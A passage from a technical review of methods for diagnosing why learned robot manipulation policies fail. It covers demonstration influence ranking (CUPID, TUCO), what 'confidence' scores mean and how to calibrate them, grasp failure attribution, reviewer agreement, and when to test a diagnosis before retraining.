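Ignoring the data selected using the feature delayed recovery far more than ignoring the data selected using influence, so the feature was much better at finding the data that had taught this skill. The feature also has a name that describes what the selected moments share. But somebody has to find the right feature first, and the experiment suppressed a useful skill rather than repairing a failure. To repair one, an engineer could use the same search to find moments in the demonstrations where the feature for closing the gripper was active while the gripper was too far from the bowl, then retrain without them.

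### Runs, computing time and newer methods

CUPID needs the robot to run many times before it can rank the demonstrations. In two simulated tasks, the ranking settled after 25 to 50 runs, and in a harder task with two arms it took 50 to 100. The experiments on the physical arm used 25 runs. Scoring all the demonstrations takes about as much computation as training the policy.

The method ranks demonstrations but doesn't determine how many to remove. One always ranks last, even if none is at fault. In one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration lowered the policy's success, while in another, about 15% of the data was enough.

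Scoring demonstrations with a small policy can reduce the computation needed to choose them for a large one. The demonstrations that CUPID chose for diffusion policies also improved π0 on TuckBox and on a rope-tying task. The researchers attribute this to faults in the data that would harm any policy, such as an unreliable strategy. They did not test this reuse on Bookshelf, where the fault is a shortcut that π0 might not have learned. *ATHENA* (2026) instead adapts CUPID's scoring to π0 itself.

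Other recent work tries to reduce the noise in the scores or the computation they require, mostly to choose better training data rather than to explain failures. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) found that ordinary influence scores on robot demonstrations are noisy and favour redundant data. It measures influence on a few held-back demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and scores each recorded step by its largest influence on any step in them instead of its average. This raised success by up to 23.2% in simulation and 30.0% on a real robot compared with methods that select data by similarity. Because the calculation includes no failed runs, the scores can't link a demonstration to a particular failure. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) avoids the extra training run by passing candidate and target demonstrations through a pretrained policy.

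Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TUCO*, address a different weakness. CUPID adds up a demonstration's effects on all the runs, so two demonstrations can get the same score although one contributed to dropped books and the other to missed grasps. TUCO keeps the effect on each run separate:

xᵢ = uᵢŷ + zᵢ

Here xᵢ lists the effects of demonstration i on the runs, and ŷ is the vector of the runs' returns, scaled to length 1. The number uᵢ carries the same information as CUPID's score, and zᵢ holds the differences that the score leaves out. TUCO selects demonstrations that have high scores and differ from those already chosen. On three real tasks, policies trained with the selected simulated demonstrations had success rates 65, 35 and 80 percentage points higher than policies trained with all the simulated demonstrations.

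An engineer could use the same lists to group demonstrations by the failures they contributed to, which would make it easier to see what each group has in common. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this, and on the real robot they scored demonstrations only against successful runs.

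## What confidence in a diagnosis means

An influence score ranks demonstrations, but it isn't the probability that one of them caused a failure. Other methods produce numbers that look more like probabilities, and researchers often call them confidence. The word covers four different quantities:

- **Fit** is how well an explanation accounts for something a person did, such as a push on the arm.
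- **Probability within a list** compares a fixed set of possible causes and divides 100% among them.
- **Probability of failure** is the chance that the robot is failing, whatever the reason.
- **Probability that the diagnosis is right** is the chance that the named cause produced the failure.

The owner of the coffee arm needs to know how likely the diagnosis is to be right before she lets anyone retrain the arm. None of the methods in the earlier sections reports this.

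| Method | What it reports | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Situational confidence (β̂) | How efficiently a push changed a known reward feature | Fit |
| Shifted confidence (β̂_Δ) | The same, with the paths moved to the object's training place | Fit |
| ASQ | Which set of features the person most likely neglected | Probability within a list |
| MIND's alarm | A weighted sum that rises when the robot is failing | Score for failure, not a probability |
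| RoboART | The success rate to expect after a given change to the scene | Probability of failure, before the robot runs |
| IMPACT-VLA | How much each input contributed to success in each phase | Size of an effect |
| CUPID | A ranking of demonstrations by influence | Size of an effect |
| DFA | The smallest edit that makes the policy act as the person did | No confidence |

Confusing these quantities can lead to serious mistakes. For example, an engineer who trusted MIND's notes on OpenVLA as much as its alarm would usually have been wrong about the type of failure.

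### Light pushes and high scores

β̂ has no upper limit, so it can't be a probability. It also depends on how hard the person pushes. For an arm with seven joints and λ = 1, β̂ is 7 divided by twice the wasted effort, which is the part of the squared push that the feature doesn't explain.

Suppose the owner gives the arm a nudge of squared size 0.25 that no known feature explains. The waste is 0.25, so β̂ is 14. She then gives it a push of squared size 25, and the laptop feature explains 90% of that. The waste is 2.5, so β̂ is 1.4. The robot's confidence is therefore ten times higher for the nudge, even though it can't explain any of it.

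This happens because, in the model, a person with a given level of carelessness wastes about the same amount of effort on every push. A light push can't waste much, so it looks careful.

Dividing β̂ by the value that a completely unexplained push of the same size would get, k/(2λ‖u_H‖²), removes the dependence on size:

| Push | Squared size | Share explained | β̂ | β̂ divided by the unexplained value |
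|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light nudge | 0.25 | 0% | 14 | 1 |
| Hard push | 25 | 50% | 0.28 | 2 |
| Hard push | 25 | 90% | 1.4 | 10 |

The rescaled value equals 1/(1 − s), where s is the share explained. This division is not part of the published method, and its drawback is that a very light push can get a high value if its direction happens to fit a feature. Such a push may just be a sleeve brushing against the arm, in which case its direction means nothing.

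The β that Bobu and colleagues estimate from whole demonstrations has a similar problem. Doubling every weight in θ and halving β gives exactly the same predictions, so they fix the length of θ at 1 before comparing values of β. Even then, β depends on the units of the features. If there is only one feature, switching it from metres to centimetres makes the β estimated from the same demonstrations one hundredth as large. A β of 10 in one task is therefore not necessarily better than a β of 0.1 in another.

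### Turning a fit into a probability

To decide what counts as a high β̂, Bobu and colleagues use the curves that they fitted to the pushes of 12 people, one for explained pushes (E = 1) and one for unexplained pushes (E = 0). Each feature has its own pair of curves. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new push is an explained one:

P(E=1 | β̂) = p(β̂ | E=1)P(E=1) / [p(β̂ | E=1)P(E=1) + p(β̂ | E=0)P(E=0)]

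The choice of λ does not affect the probability as long as the new β̂ and the calibration data use the same λ, because doubling λ halves the new β̂ and every value in the calibration data.

The range of β̂ values used to recognize explained pushes doesn't account for differences between people. If someone pushes in the same directions as the original participants but with half the force, her squared efforts are a quarter of theirs and her β̂ values are four times as high, so her unexplained pushes may fall in the range for explained ones. Using a different arm could also shift the values, since the same hand movement may require different torques at the joints.

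The calculation also needs a starting probability, P(E=1), which Bobu and colleagues set to one half. Suppose a particular β̂ is four times as likely for explained pushes as for unexplained ones. With equal starting probabilities, the robot is 80% sure that its features explain the push. But if someone has rearranged the table, perhaps only one push in ten concerns a feature that still works there. The probability is then

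(0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 31%

The push and the fitted curves are the same in both cases. Only the mix of pushes has changed, as one would expect after a distribution shift.

Another setting, ν, controls how much the robot expects the features to vary when a push is unexplained, and so affects how much it learns. Bobu and colleagues show that a very high or very low ν makes the robot treat every push as explained. They choose ν from the same calibration data and have no automatic way to repeat the calibration. For a new robot or task, someone would probably have to recruit people again and tell them what to correct.

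### What low confidence can mean

Even a well-calibrated low value has several possible causes:

| Reason for a low β̂ | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The robot lacks the feature | β̂ stays low after the shift and after repeated pushes |
| The feature stayed behind when its object moved | β̂_Δ is high |
| The person pushed carelessly | The unexplained part of the push changes direction from one push to the next |
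| The robot has the wrong model of how people push | The unexplained part depends on the person or where she stands |

Repeated pushes help separate carelessness from a missing feature. In an invented example, the owner always pushes the arm the same distance away from the laptop, but each push also has a random sideways part that is equally large on average. The laptop feature explains about half of a typical push. If the robot averages ten pushes, the sideways parts mostly cancel, and their squared size falls to about a tenth. The feature then explains 1/1.1, or about 91%, of the average push. If the sideways part were deliberate, say because she wanted the cup farther from a window, it would not cancel, and the feature would still explain only half.

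A consistent sideways part can appear even when no feature is missing. Someone sitting at the corner of the table may be unable to push the arm directly away from the laptop, so all her pushes go off at the same angle. The fault then lies in the robot's assumption that people choose the push that takes the least effort on the arm. Asking her to correct the same path from another chair would test this, because the angle would change if her position caused it. Neither Bobu and colleagues nor Lourenço and colleagues have a test that distinguishes a wrong set of features from a wrong model of the person.

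The computation can also go wrong. Bobu and colleagues use a numerical solver to find the smallest push that would explain a correction, and a poor starting guess can make it return a bad result. They found that starting from a guess that violates the constraint, such as zero, gives reasonable answers. But if the solver got stuck at zero, even a perfectly aimed correction would look unexplained.

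### Why high confidence can be wrong

The robot can't assign any probability to a cause that isn't on its list. In the earlier invented example, ASQ calculated a 71% probability that the person had neglected only her distance from the laptop. The calculation assumes that one of the four sets it compared is correct. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she was varying her distance from the laptop to avoid a cable, for which the robot has no feature. The probability that she neglected only her distance from the laptop is then 0.7 × 71%, or about 50%.

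The probabilities also depend on how an engineer divides up the list of candidate features. If a push fits a laptop feature and a vase feature equally well, and both start out equally likely, each gets 50%. If the engineer replaces the laptop feature with separate screen and keyboard features that fit just as well, and all three start out equally likely, the vase feature's probability drops to 33%, even though the push is the same.

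When two possible causes moved together, both can fit well. For example, the laptop and vase on a tray get the same β̂_Δ for a given feature. More pushes in the same scene would increase the robot's certainty that the feature has moved, but would not show which object it should follow.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot with a rich enough set of features may always find some explanation for a single input, so it needs many varied inputs to detect that its features are wrong. Suppose the inputs are pushes, and a wrong feature has a 30% chance of fitting any one of them. The chance that it fits five independent pushes is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if the vase stands beside the laptop during all five, the pushes aren't independent, and a vase feature that fits one will probably fit the rest.

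### Failures after an unfamiliar grasp

A learned diagnosis can also become unreliable when the robot does something it didn't do in the training data. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that choose a grasp and then use it to carry out a task. Such a task can fail because the robot gripped a part of the object that the task needs free, because the object slipped, or because the policy that took over after the grasp acted badly. A network called the discriminator takes the grasp and a summary of what happened as input, and gives each of these causes a percentage, with the three adding up to 100%.

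To create training labels without asking people to judge each failure, the researchers had the robot repeat the task with the same grasp and small variations. They labelled clearly unsuitable grasps first. If the robot succeeded at least 80% of the time with one of the remaining grasps, they blamed its occasional failures on the policy. If it succeeded at most 20% of the time and the object slipped or fell, they blamed the grasp. They discarded the cases in between or gave them less definite labels.

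These rules are sensible, but the success rate depends on the policy as well as the grasp. A policy that jerks the arm might shake the object out of a sound grasp in most trials, and the rule would then label the grasp as the cause. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are not the true causes.

For several choices of the two limits, the diagnoses matched the labels almost perfectly. But the labels came from the same rule that the network had learned from, so the match shows only that the network learned the rule and doesn't test whether the rule is right. The limits also affected training. In one series of experiments, the final policy succeeded 80.7% of the time with limits of 20% and 80%, but only 59.3% when a single limit of 45% forced almost every case into a definite category.

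Xu and colleagues warn that the discriminator can become unstable when the robot grips an object in an unfamiliar place or at an unfamiliar angle. They therefore compare the new grasp with similar ones from earlier runs. A second network represents each grasp as a point, with grasps that led to the same outcome close together. The nearest known grasps then vote on the cause, and the system combines the vote p_E with the discriminator's answer p_D:

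p = (1 − α)p_D + αp_E

The less confident the discriminator is, the larger α is. In an invented example, the discriminator assigns a probability of 50% to the policy, 40% to slipping and 10% to an unsuitable grasp. Of five equally similar neighbours, four failed because of slipping and one because of the policy. With α = 0.5, the combined probabilities are 35% for the policy, 60% for slipping and 5% for an unsuitable grasp, so the most likely cause changes from the policy to slipping.

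The neighbours can do little about a confident mistake. If the discriminator had given 95% to the policy, α might be only 0.1, and the combined probability for the policy would still be 87.5%. The vote has a weakness of its own. A neighbour's weight is

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ/t) / Σₗ exp(sₗ/t)

where sⱼ is its similarity to the new grasp and t sets how strongly similarity counts. Lowering every similarity by the same amount leaves all the weights unchanged. A grasp unlike anything the robot has tried can therefore receive a unanimous vote from neighbours that are all far away.

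The diagnoses do seem to help with training. These are average success rates for π0.5 on eight simulated tasks:

| What the researchers updated | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.5% |
| Only the policy after the grasp | 27.3% |
| Only the choice of grasp | 6.6% |
| Both, without a diagnosis | 58.1% |
| Both, guided by the diagnosis | 72.0% |

(The results for PPO, one of the four other learning methods they tried, look less reliable. The published table gives identical figures for picking up a cube and pulling a cube in all three partial versions.)

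Updating only one side made the robot perform much worse, perhaps because the policy then had to continue from grasps that didn't suit it. The most relevant comparison is between the bottom two rows, which differ by about 14 percentage points. This gain is evidence that the probabilities are useful for deciding what to train, but it doesn't show how often the most probable cause was the real one.

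### When reviewers agree

Human judgements can serve as a standard for automatic diagnoses, provided that different people agree. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined a simulated robot that moves around a kitchen and uses one model to plan and another to act. The robot failed in 81 of 100 attempts. The researchers attributed 17 of these failures to planning, 21 to navigation or a badly placed base, and 43 to handling the object.

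The diagnosis for each failure was the earliest error that prevented success and that the robot never corrected. If the robot missed a grasp and later placed nothing on the shelf, the failure counted as a grasping failure. If it picked up the object on a second attempt and then dropped it, the missed grasp didn't count. An AI system, Codex, suggested three diagnoses for each failure, and people checked them against the video, the planner's history and the simulator's record of where everything was.

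To test how consistent such judgements are, three reviewers independently classified 30 failures. All three chose the same broad category in 26 cases. The researchers also report a κ of 0.86, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the reviewers split two to one on each of the four disputed cases, pairs of reviewers agreed 91% of the time on average. Reviewers who picked categories at random, in proportion to how common they were, would agree about 38% of the time. Agreement corrected for chance is therefore (0.91 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.86.

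In another test, the reviewers used 11 narrower categories and didn't know which version of the system had produced each failure. All three agreed in 24 of 30 cases, and the majority's choice matched the original label in 27. That is a 90% match, but with only 30 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Most disagreements were between related problems, such as putting an object in the wrong place and losing it on the way.

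The agreement is good, but some of it could come from shared information. Wang and colleagues say they hid the system's version from reviewers in the test with narrow categories, but they don't mention hiding Codex's suggestions in either test. The reviewers also knew the objects' exact positions from the simulator, information nobody would have in a real kitchen.

More importantly, the reviewers were classifying where an attempt went wrong, not what the policy relied on. If π0.5 closed the gripper where a bottle used to be, all three reviewers would probably choose "grasp misalignment or empty grasp". They would be right, but their agreement would be no evidence of whether the arm went there because of the scene or the instruction.

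### Testing explanations against known causes

A method's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the method's diagnoses are correct, so about 80% of the diagnoses made with 80% confidence should be right. Checking this requires failures with known causes, which engineers can create by deliberately adding a spurious correlation to a policy's training data. The Bookshelf experiment, for example, paired one background with one way of pulling out a book.

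For the coffee arm, an engineer could train many policies, some with the vase always beside the laptop and others with different coincidences. A policy may not rely on the coincidence in its training data, so she would have to move the vase and run each policy again to check. She could then compare the method's diagnoses with the confirmed causes. If 30 of the 50 diagnoses it gave 90% confidence were right, she should treat its 90% as 60%.

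This correction applies only to similar failures. For example, RoboART's threshold made its predictions match the success rate in ordinary scenes, but the predictions were off by an average of 10 to 19 percentage points in changed scenes.

A method can rank every correct diagnosis above every wrong one and still be poorly calibrated. If it assigns 99% confidence to every correct diagnosis and 98% to every wrong one, the scores separate the two groups perfectly. But none of the diagnoses given 98% confidence are correct, when about 98% of them should be.

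An explanation should also be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the policy computes and doesn't merely look plausible to a person. One way to test this is to replace the policy's trained weights with random ones and repeat the analysis. If a saliency map still highlights the laptop, the highlight probably comes from the laptop's outline in the image and not from anything the policy learned. MIND's feature names passed a comparable check with an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

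Passing this test shows only that an explanation depends on training. A stronger test changes whatever the explanation ranks highest and measures the effect. Kim and Park, for example, replaced the top-ranked inputs and ran the robot again. But even a faithful ranking doesn't give a calibrated probability that the top input caused a particular failure.

It also matters whether people would notice if a robot confidently named the wrong feature. The user study by Merker and colleagues didn't test this, because the robot always named the right feature when it explained what it was uncertain about.

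### Asking, testing or adapting

How sure the engineer needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a diagnosis is right with probability p, a wrong repair costs W, and a test that settles the question costs T. Repairing the robot immediately has an expected cost from mistakes of (1 − p)W, so testing first is worthwhile if

T < (1 − p)W

For example, an engineer believes that the coffee arm steers by the vase and plans to spend four hours recording new demonstrations with the vase in different places. Moving the vase and running the arm several times would take 12 minutes. The test is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong diagnosis is above 12/240, or 5%. MIND's notes on OpenVLA, which gave the right type of failure about 31% of the time, would be far too unreliable to justify skipping the test. But if the robot would only adjust a weight, and the owner could reverse a bad adjustment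 with another push, a 12-minute test would waste her time.

A test of this kind shows what the policy relies on, but no number of test runs will show whether the vase matters to the owner, so the robot should ask her if it doesn't know.

Less probable diagnoses are sometimes worth asking about too. In ASQ's invented example, the robot would ask about the laptop alone. But the total probability that the person neglected the cup's height, with or without the laptop, is 20%, and if carrying the cup at the wrong height could scald someone, the robot should also ask about the height. It can't ask about everything, because too many questions burden people and make their answers worse, as Merker and colleagues point out.

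Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot with low confidence could stop and ask if it is working on a task with a person, or ignore pushes it can't explain and carry on if it is assisting someone at close range. Ignoring a push protects the robot from learning the wrong thing, but it can be dangerous. If the owner is pushing the arm away from her laptop or her face, the arm should at least stop, even if it can't tell what she means.

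For safety-critical tasks, Lourenço and colleagues suggest requiring a higher β̂_Δ before the robot assigns a feature to the moved object. This would prevent some wrong translations but also reject some correct ones. The higher threshold is safer only if the arm waits for help after rejecting an explanation. Otherwise, it keeps using its old features and carrying coffee over the keyboard.

A robot can also adapt in proportion to its confidence in the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues weight each failed attempt by the probability that the policy was at fault, so an attempt with a 35% probability counts for 35% of its usual weight when they retrain the policy. If the attempt actually failed because the object slipped, the policy still learns from a failure it didn't cause, but less than it would at full weight.

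They are more cautious about changing which situations the policy practises. A grasp qualifies for extra practice only after at least five diagnosed attempts, and only if the average probability that the policy is the cause is at least 65%, with at most 25% for slipping and at most 20% for an unsuitable grasp. For policies that learn by trial and error, the extra practice makes up 20% of training, which limits the damage if the diagnosis is wrong.
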